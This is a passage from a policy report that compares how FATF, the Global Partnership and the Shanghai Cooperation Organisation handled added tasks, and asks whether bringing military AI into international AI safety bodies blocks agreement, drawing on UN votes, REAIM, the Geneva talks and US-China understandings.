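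Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in the working paper *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, re-examined the evidence and questioned whether markets cause listed governments to change their laws. Governments might instead do so because a listing embarrasses them or because powerful states press them to. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, still considered it an open question whether grey-listing disrupts cross-border finance, since grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions.

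There is better evidence that FATF's standards as a whole affect the economy. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) used the fact that FATF reviews countries at different times to estimate these effects. Stronger policies against money laundering reduced trade between countries by 4% on average but raised foreign direct investment by 8%. The loss of trade was much smaller where a country's policies became more like those of its trading partners. These results don't separate the effects of FATF's old task from those of its new ones, but they suggest that governments have economic reasons both to resist the standards and to adopt them.

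The dispute about markets matters for AI because an AI body could publish a list of countries that fail to supervise their developers. If investors and banks react to such a list on their own, the body could expect it to have some effect. If the pressure comes mainly from powerful states, the list will achieve little against those states, which are also the ones with advanced AI.

### The old task and the new ones compared

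The table compares the three tasks using FATF's own ratings. It shows the share of countries that reviewers rated as effective, meaning they got one of the top two marks out of four.

| Work | FATF members | Members of regional bodies only |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | 32% | 1% |
| Confiscating the proceeds of crime | 39% | 12% |
| Investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing | 71% | 25% |
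| Stopping terrorists from moving money and misusing charities | 32% | 9% |
| Applying UN sanctions on proliferation financing | 48% | 18% |

FATF members did far better at prosecuting terrorist financing than money laundering, though they had been working on money laundering for 12 years longer. At first this looks like dilution, as if police and prosecutors had neglected the old task for the new one.

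The ratings can't support that strong a conclusion, because reviewers judge countries against the risks they face. A country with hardly any terrorists may need only a few terrorist financing cases to be rated effective. Almost every country has drug dealers, fraudsters and tax evaders, and many have corrupt officials, so prosecutors have to bring many more cases to get the same rating for money laundering. They also tend to bring easy cases, in which criminals launder their own profits, rather than pursue professionals who launder money for others.

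FATF began to rate effectiveness only in the round of reviews that started in 2013, 12 years after it took on terrorist financing, so nobody can tell from these ratings whether prosecutors were better at money laundering cases before 2001.

The later results are weaker for both new tasks. In July 2025 FATF reported that 69% of the countries reviewed had major or structural deficiencies in pursuing terrorist financing. The National's *Terror financing investigations have 'significant holes' globally, report says* (2025) gives the number reviewed as 194. FATF also reported that only 16% were effective on proliferation financing, compared with about a quarter of the 120 countries in the earlier review. The results could be weaker without any country having got worse, because the later reviews probably covered more countries outside FATF's own membership, which had done worse from the start.

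The new tasks did bring quick changes in the law. After a series of attacks in 2015, FATF checked whether 194 countries and territories had made terrorist financing a crime. By the end, all but four had, and 27 had extended their laws to cover people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups. Ministers will pass such laws quickly after an attack, but few voters ask for a crackdown on shell companies, which is perhaps why the original task rarely gets the same attention.

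### What happened to the work on money laundering?

Anti-money-laundering laws and institutions improved a good deal after FATF widened its scope. According to FATF, the share of countries whose financial intelligence units met its requirements rose from about 45% in one round of reviews to 91% in the next. An international group that links these units grew from 13 members in 1995 to 165 in 2020. The added task gave governments another reason to fund the units, which look for terrorists' money as well as laundered money.

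Results are much poorer. Reviewers found that banks and other businesses in 97% of the 120 countries did too little to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 9% of the countries were effective at finding out who really owns a company. Governments recover a tiny fraction of the proceeds of crime.

One sign consistent with some dilution is FATF's long delay in revising its original standards on recovering criminals' assets. According to FATF (2025), its members changed them in 2023–24 for the first time since 1990. In the meantime, they had added terrorism, proliferation and cryptocurrencies to its remit. The delay may also have had simpler causes, because confiscation affects property rights and national courts, where governments are slow to accept outside advice.

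The other sign is the pace of the reviews. From 2013 to the end of 2021, reviewers completed reports on 120 of 205 countries and territories, or about 13 a year. At that rate, a full round would take more than 15 years. The pandemic slowed the reviews, and judging effectiveness takes longer than reading laws, but reviewing three tasks also takes longer than reviewing one. FATF has since decided to shorten the cycle. It still reviews all three tasks together, as in the reports on Canada and Türkiye that it adopted in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). A joint review is surely cheaper than sending three teams.

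Outside measures don't settle the question. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) rates the risk of money laundering and related crimes in 177 countries and territories on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 5.28 in 2025, almost the same as the 5.30 of the year before. The index measures how vulnerable countries are, not how much money criminals launder, and 35% of each score comes from FATF's own reviews. A country can therefore improve its score by doing better in FATF's reviews, whether or not money laundering falls.

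On balance, FATF seems to have gained tools and political support from its wider scope without losing much on its original task, which was already going badly. It has kept adding to its agenda. It works on environmental crime, and in February 2026 its members agreed on action against fraud (FATF, 2026). Fraud produces money that criminals need to launder, so it is closer to the original task than terrorism is.

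### The harm to charities

FATF's added work on terrorism also affected people who had nothing to do with money laundering or terrorist financing. Terrorists have sometimes used charities to raise or move money, so one of FATF's recommendations tells governments to protect non-profit organisations from such misuse. Critics say some governments use the recommendation as an excuse to control groups they dislike.

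Suppose a country has 10,000 charities, and 50 of them send money to war zones. A careful government would look closely at those 50, but a less careful one, or one with other motives, might require all 10,000 to get permission for every foreign donation and say that FATF expects it. It could then refuse permission to a group that monitors elections.

FATF found that in 2022, 59% of its members and 81% of the other countries did not base their supervision of charities on risk. ECNL (2026), a non-profit that works on civil society law, surveyed partner organisations in Central Europe, the Western Balkans, Central Asia and the countries between the EU and Russia. It collected their experiences of cross-border repression and of foreign-agent laws, which single out groups that get money or support from abroad. Such a survey can show how the harm occurs, but not how common it is.

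FATF accepts part of the criticism. It has said that measures should be proportionate, leave legitimate charities alone and protect humanitarian work. But reviewers assess a country only every few years, and a ministry can do a lot of damage between reviews.

This kind of harm would not show up in any measure of dilution, because FATF could be doing its original task as well as before. An AI body could cause similar harm if it expanded its work to cover misuse and asked governments to monitor who uses advanced models, because some governments would watch journalists more closely than criminals.

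### The Global Partnership: new regions, then new hazards

The G8 (the G7 plus Russia) created the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction at its 2002 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. American officials had worried about Soviet nuclear material since the 1990s, and the attacks of 2001 made nuclear terrorism seem more urgent. Loukianova describes the partnership as a high-level way to coordinate funding pledges for projects that were often already under way, mainly on nuclear and chemical weapons. Countries outside the G8 could also contribute.

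The members promised up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. Most of the early work was in Russia, where the priorities were to destroy chemical weapons, take apart old nuclear submarines, secure nuclear material and find civilian jobs for weapons scientists.

In 2008 G8 leaders agreed that the partnership should deal with such threats worldwide, and in 2011 they extended it beyond its original ten years, with biological security among the priorities. Membership grew from the original eight to about 30 countries and the European Union. The G8 leaders did not set another joint funding target like the one set in 2002.

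There is little sign that the wider scope harmed the partnership's original work. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, in 2017. But the case is a weak test of dilution, because the work in Russia was shrinking for other reasons. Some of it was complete, Russia could afford more of the rest, and its relations with the other members broke down in 2014 over Ukraine. By then, a partnership that could spend money only in Russia would have had very little to do, so the wider scope gave it a reason to continue.

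The partnership could also widen its scope easily because each donor chooses its own projects, so few decisions have to be made jointly. A government that cares about nuclear smuggling can pay for radiation detectors at a port while another pays for a safer laboratory in West Africa, and neither needs the other's consent. The gift baskets at the nuclear security summits worked in a similar way.

Biological security may also have appealed more to the countries that received the money. A laboratory that can identify a deliberately released germ can also identify a natural outbreak, so few governments would refuse one. By contrast, a country with no nuclear material gains little from help guarding it.

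The danger in this model is that donors have limited money. If a foreign ministry has a fixed $50 million a year for the partnership and moves $20 million of it to biology, nuclear security loses $20 million. It loses nothing if the health ministry contributes $20 million of its own for biology instead. Total pledges cannot show which of these happened, since the partnership can appear to be doing more than ever in either case.

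### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation: new members, new quarrels

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) grew out of successful border talks. In 1996 and 1997 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit their armed forces along the old Soviet–Chinese border. In 2001 they founded the SCO with Uzbekistan and made the fight against "terrorism, separatism and extremism" its main security task. Members share information about suspects through the SCO's anti-terrorism office in Tashkent and hold joint military exercises.

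Economic cooperation was on the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's agenda from early on, but it moved slowly. China proposed a development bank in 2010, and Russia was wary of a bank in which most of the money would be China's. Leaders agreed to set it up only in 2025, at the Tianjin summit. They also backed cooperation on AI, where they emphasised every country's equal right to develop and use the technology rather than its dangers.

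The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) achieved so little on economics for so long that this work seems unlikely to have crowded out security. New members were more of a problem. India and Pakistan joined in 2017, followed by Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024. India and Pakistan each accuse the other of supporting terrorists, and because the SCO decides by consensus, either can block a decision.

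The consequences were visible in 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April. In June India's defence minister refused to sign a joint statement with his SCO counterparts because the draft did not mention the attack, and the meeting ended without one. The leaders did condemn the attack, along with attacks in Pakistan, at the Tianjin summit just over two months later. Members could still reach consensus on counter-terrorism, the organisation's central security task, but they needed a summit to agree on a few sentences about it.

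The widening cannot explain all the SCO's weaknesses. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, both founding members, fought on their border in September 2022 while SCO leaders were meeting in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. The SCO had never had the power to stop a war between members. But China and its Central Asian neighbours settled most of their shared borders well before India and Pakistan joined, and those agreements have held.

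The SCO's gains are harder to identify. It brings India, Pakistan and China together, which few other security bodies do, and its size gives it more international influence. But India and Pakistan still fought in May 2025, eight years after they joined. The anti-terrorism office publishes too little for outsiders to judge how much useful information its members share. Human rights groups also object that "separatism and extremism" can cover peaceful opponents, a complaint similar to the one about FATF and charities.

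### What separates the cases

| Added task | Did it use the same tools? | Did members agree on the threat? | Could one member block the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF: terrorist financing | Mostly | Yes, after September 2001 | Not a country's listing or a bank's checks, in practice |
| FATF: proliferation financing | Partly; it relies on UN sanctions lists | Broadly, through those sanctions | A permanent member of the UN Security Council can block new sanctions |
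| Global Partnership: biological security | The same funding method, but different experts | Yes, though priorities differed | No, donors choose their own projects |
| SCO: economics and AI | No | Largely a matter of opportunities, not threats | Yes |
| SCO: terrorism, after India and Pakistan joined | Yes | No | Yes |

Shared tools explain much of FATF's record, because it could ask the same banks and reviewers to look for something else. Shared tools are not enough on their own. The SCO had the same anti-terrorism office after 2017 as before, but two of its members disagreed about who counted as a terrorist.

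Agreement about the threat seems to matter more than whether the subject is new, particularly in a body that works by consensus. The original members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) had similar governments and enemies. An AI body might have less trouble adding a subject that all its members fear, such as criminals using AI to attack banks, than adding a member that sees the original subject differently.

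A body can also protect itself if it can keep working without a member that has fallen out with the rest. FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023 (FATF, *Fourth round ratings*) and continued its reviews. The SCO could hardly suspend India and carry on in the same way.

There is limited evidence on how funding affects the outcome. New funds should make it easier to add a task without neglecting the old one, as they apparently did at Britain's AI institute. But FATF's system leaves most of the cost to governments and banks, and the Global Partnership's members never repeated their joint pledge of 2002. Neither of these last two cases shows clearly what would have happened with more or less money.

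Comparing how long broad and narrow organisations last, or how well they perform, can easily mislead. Governments like to give new tasks to bodies that already work, as they did with FATF in 2001, so strong bodies will tend to be broad even if breadth does nothing for them. Older bodies have also had more time to collect tasks than those that failed early. A fair test would compare similar bodies before and after one of them took on a new task, using a measure that existed at both times. FATF's effectiveness ratings started too late to test its 2001 expansion this way.

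The most useful lesson for AI may be about timing. FATF had 12 years to develop its standards and reviews before it took on terrorist financing, and the Global Partnership had six years before its leaders looked beyond the former Soviet Union. An AI body that took on several problems at its foundation would have no proven tools to use across them. The AI safety institutes have only recently begun to agree on how to test models, and none of the main AI forums yet has anything like FATF's reviews or lists.

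## Does adding military AI block agreement?

FATF and the Global Partnership mostly added tasks that their members already agreed on. Military AI would be harder for an AI safety body to add, because the states that lead in AI also want it for their armed forces. Most civilian AI bodies have avoided the problem by excluding military AI from their scope. States discuss it in separate forums, which have produced little so far.

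### Three ways to leave out the armed forces

When the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue, it limited the activities of both "to the non-military domain". This exclusion widened during the negotiations. An early draft mentioned only that the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the two bodies, concerned the non-military domain. The next draft excluded military AI from the resolution itself, and by 17 July 2025 the exclusion covered all activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

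The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024 that leaves out "matters relating to national defence". According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took these words from the organisation's statute, which has kept it out of defence since 1949. A second clause lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security. The United States and Israel negotiated as observers and would probably not have accepted outside rules on their intelligence services.

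The EU's AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled this exemption in the final stages of the talks, but the idea was older. ECNL (2022) quotes an earlier compromise text in which the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council described international law as a more suitable framework for military AI. Recital 24 of the Act gives the same reason and also cites the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

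In all three cases, the exclusion came partly from an existing limit. A new AI body would have no such limit, so its founders would have to decide whether to exclude military AI. The three exclusions also work differently in practice, for example when a company sells the same AI system to a hospital and an air force.

| Text | What it leaves out | What happens to the shared system |
|---|---|---|
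| UN resolution on the panel and Dialogue | All AI for military purposes | The panel may assess only its civilian uses |
| Council of Europe convention | National defence, and national security if a party wishes | The convention covers the hospital's use but not the air force's |
| EU AI Act | Systems with only military, defence or security purposes | The seller must comply because the system also has a civilian purpose |

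The EU version leaves the smallest gap. Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, points out that even a system built only for the military comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian purposes.

Exemptions for national security are harder to limit than those for defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the one in the convention a "blanket exemption". The Council of Europe reads it more narrowly and says the convention still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But SecurityWeek notes that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as national security. A ministry could buy a face recognition system to find thieves, use it on protesters and then claim the exemption.

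### What an exclusion does to verification

Armed forces use many of the same general-purpose models as civilians, so critics can argue that a body with a military exclusion will never verify much. Suppose states agree to report every very large training run, the computation that produces a new model. One country has ten data centres big enough for such a run and declares two of them military. Inspectors can visit the other eight, but a government that wants to hide a run will use one of the military sites. Its rivals know this and may start to hide runs of their own.

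The exclusion matters much less if the aim is to prevent carelessness, because a company that is not trying to deceive anyone will train its models in a civilian data centre, where inspectors can find its mistakes.

Including the armed forces would not solve the problem unless they let inspectors in. Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors do visit military sites, but the treaty's members have agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether. No major power plans to give up military AI, so armed forces would still have reasons to keep inspectors out.

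For now, the objection that adding military AI would block agreement applies to a future body, because none of the main AI forums verifies compliance. The UN's panel is not allowed to assess how AI performs in war, so it loses evidence rather than access.

The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* in turn excludes civilian AI. A model that both a navy and a bank use therefore falls partly under this resolution and partly under the civilian one, and neither covers the model as a whole. If the navy finds a dangerous fault in it, neither resolution makes anyone responsible for telling the bank.

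### REAIM loses signatures

At the REAIM summits, states discuss military AI without a veto or any legal duties. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a modest plan of action in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating states endorsed the text, according to UNN's *US and China refuse joint declaration on military AI use*, which relays a Reuters report. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

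The text contained 20 principles. States affirmed that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI, and they encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and staff training. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee such weapons, but only where consistent with national security. These demands are mild, and several states with large armed forces accepted them, including Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine.

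The participants gave three explanations for the low number. Yasmin Afina of the UN's disarmament institute, who advised the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with policies more specific than those in the earlier texts. Several delegates said tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign any joint agreement. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments see the need for restraint but do not want to limit themselves while their rivals press ahead.

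Only Brekelmans's explanation has much to do with armed forces, and it also applies to civilian AI, where governments fear falling behind too.

### How the Geneva talks ended with "elaborate"

The parties to the weapons convention had more success at first. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2026) reported that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines these weapons. They agreed under the consensus rule, so the rule does not prevent all agreement, but it gave reluctant states a chance to weaken the text. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a human check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

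In November the parties had to decide whether to start negotiating rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations, to be finished within a year. The United States suggested five years, and France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

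Russia spent much of the week on procedural disputes. On Monday it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and delegates had to continue in informal sessions. On Thursday it asked for changes to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Finally, it rejected the word "negotiate", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Early on Saturday the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

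Several countries besides Russia opposed binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays The Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says that European and NATO states were generally open to a new protocol, so its account of their positions is not quite consistent. China and Iran were also open to one. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept.

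The week also damaged the convention's older work. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the parties from reviewing how states apply the convention. The review would have covered existing rules at a time when more civilians were dying in wars. Its loss is the most direct sign of dilution in any of the talks on military AI. Russia might have started a dispute over observers at any review conference, but it had more reason to do so at one that was about to decide on autonomous weapons.

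### What the General Assembly's votes show

The UN General Assembly allows a cleaner comparison, because the same states vote on civilian and military AI under the same majority rule. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the results of two December 2025 votes on military AI. WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the vote on the civilian panel's members. The last vote in the table was in a committee, and the full Assembly was due to consider that text in December 2026. The last column gives votes in favour as a share of all votes and abstentions.

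| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general (December 2025) | 167 | 5 | 5 | 94% |
| Autonomous weapons (December 2025) | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| Human control of nuclear command systems (December 2025) | 118 | 9 | 44 | 69% |
| Members of the civilian AI panel (February 2026) | 117 | 2 | 2 | 97% |
| Russian text on access to civilian AI (November 2026) | 79 | 57 | 42 | 44% |

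The most divisive of the five texts was Russia's resolution on civilian AI, which explicitly excludes military uses. It opposes a monopoly on AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Western countries resisted the parts on sharing technology and development aid. The resolution's sponsors may have mattered as much as its contents, since CNews, a Russian technology site, lists Belarus and North Korea as co-authors.

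Excluding military AI did not keep American support for the scientific panel either. The Assembly adopted the panel's terms without a vote in August 2025, but six months later the same US administration voted against the list of members. Its representative said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate" and warned against giving authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine abstained because one of the experts was Russian. Narrowing the panel's scope further would not remove these objections, because they are to the UN and to other members.

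American opposition has also spread to subjects unrelated to AI. In October 2026 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which 178 states supported. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026) that states had adopted the same resolution by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025. An American refusal to endorse a text on military AI is therefore weak evidence that military AI is blocking agreement.

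Large majorities do not prove that states would accept limits on their armies. In the general resolution on military AI, states agreed only to informal exchanges in Geneva. Such meetings are easy to arrange. The UN's disarmament institute held a forum in October 2026, and a month earlier China's Xiangshan Forum on security drew about 2,000 people from 100 countries, including a senior Pentagon official, The Standard reported.

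The resolution on nuclear command systems went further, because states demanded that humans keep control. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it. They may have objected less to human control than to the resolution's description of it as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". If so, the sponsors lost some support by combining a demand that nuclear powers might accept with one they have resisted for decades.

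Support for action on autonomous weapons has hardly changed in four years. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that in the first committee vote, in 2023, 164 states voted in favour and five against, including Russia and India. The number in favour was 166 in 2024, 164 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Another large majority will probably not change much on its own.

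### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made some progress on military AI without other countries. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

When the United States and China agreed on their AI dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese army network, for example, officials would have to choose between the AI channel and the military one.

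The November 2026 understanding goes further than the 2024 statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons. But the best-known account of it comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it in two ways in the same interview. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

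Bessent's two descriptions differ greatly. Suppose an officer approves an attack by 500 drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack would satisfy the second description, because a human was involved in launching it, but would probably violate the first, because nobody was involved in deciding whom to strike.

The American delegation in Geneva also mentioned the talks, but according to Antena 3 it said only that the two presidents had discussed the need for human control. Both accounts come from the US government, so they cannot show what China believes it agreed to.

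Even so, military AI does not seem to have stopped the two governments from talking about other AI risks. Other disputes did not stop them either. President Trump said in September that he would not open up American technology to China, and the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips the week of the November summit. But the two governments have kept the AI channel separate from the military memorandum, so a dispute over one need not hold up the other.

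### Subject, rule or members?

Military AI could be hard to agree on because of the subject itself, because some talks require consensus, or because of who takes part. The forums differ in several ways at once, but comparing a few pairs of them comes close to isolating one cause.

The consensus rule explains why the parties in Geneva did not agree to negotiate. With a two-thirds majority rule, they would have needed 86 of 128 votes, and the roughly 100 supporters of binding rules would have been enough, assuming that most of them belong to the convention. In A Coruña, no state could block the text, yet most declined to endorse it, so the consensus rule cannot explain that result.

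Two summits in February 2026 provide the best test of whether the military subject blocks agreement. The United States and China both rejected the military text in A Coruña and later endorsed the civilian declaration from Delhi. Neither summit had the power to bind countries. This comparison alone suggests that the two countries objected to the military subject, but the Delhi text required almost nothing of them, and the evidence for that explanation is weaker once more specific civilian texts are included.

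| | General statements | Specific commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI | Delhi, February 2026: the US and China endorsed | Paris Call, November 2026: neither signed at the launch |
| Military AI | REAIM in Seoul, 2024: the US endorsed, China did not | REAIM in A Coruña, February 2026: neither endorsed |

Neither country endorsed the two specific texts, whether the subject was civilian or military. Specific commitments therefore seem to be at least as large an obstacle as military AI. The subject probably still has some effect, because the principles from A Coruña were milder than the duties in the Paris Call. The table cannot show how large that effect is, because it covers only four cases and the government in Washington changed after the first.

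The Geneva talks and the meeting between Trump and Xi took place in the same week, and both dealt with human control over weapons and required unanimity. Trump and Xi reached an understanding, while the 128 states in Geneva could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Membership surely explains part of the difference, since Russia had no seat at the bilateral talks. But the two presidents were also making a political statement, not deciding whether to begin work on a treaty.

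Removing Russia from the Geneva talks would have helped, but probably not enough to produce a treaty soon. The parties might have got the word "negotiate" into the mandate, since the Americans were looking for a compromise. But the Americans preferred five years of talks, and several European and Asian states did not want any binding rules.

Limiting talks to a group small enough to agree also has a drawback, because the states left out may feel no duty to follow the group's rules. On the last day in Geneva, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference's president because several countries outside the convention could not take part in the negotiations.

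None of these comparisons tests the question directly, because no AI safety body has yet added military AI to its agenda. REAIM and the weapons convention's talks were about military matters from the start, and the organisers of the Bridgetown summit left military AI out. The evidence suggests that states find it hard to accept firm duties on military AI, but it is much weaker on whether they would leave a safety body that began to discuss it.

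### What would show that a safety body could take it on

A first sign would be matching statements from Washington and Beijing on whether the November understanding covers every decision or only major operations. A stronger sign would be if the two governments defined an "AI incident" to include military systems and then used the channel to report one. If their talks on civilian AI then continued as planned, the main members would have shown that they can deal with both subjects at once.

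REAIM could provide another test by keeping its 20 principles unchanged at its next summit. If the United States or China endorsed them, the earlier refusals would seem to have resulted from the politics of early 2026. With softer wording, nobody could tell whether the countries had accepted the subject or only the weaker text.

A safety body could also run its own trial of adding military AI. It might start with a topic that requires no military secrets, such as a shared method for testing how a planning model performs when given false data. The body should put this in a separate document, so that a state could reject it and still sign the safety text. Observers could then compare the two meetings before the change with the two after it. They should check whether the United States and China still came, sent officials of the same rank, and made and kept as many safety commitments.

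Attendance alone would not be enough, since states will readily attend a discussion that commits them to nothing. The military document would need at least one duty that a member could visibly break, such as reporting within three days if an AI system fires without authorisation. The trial would count against a wider scope if a leading state made a military exclusion a condition of staying, or if a dispute over weapons used up the time for safety, as happened to the review of the older rules in Geneva.

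The Geneva experts' 2028 deadline will also be informative. If the United States and Russia accept a binding protocol, it will be much harder to claim that the main military powers will never accept limits in this field. If they refuse, the majority may write a treaty elsewhere, as states did with cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says states can agree on such a treaty in 15 months. A treaty without the largest armies could still protect many civilians, but a safety body for advanced AI could not follow that example, because it needs the United States and China as members.
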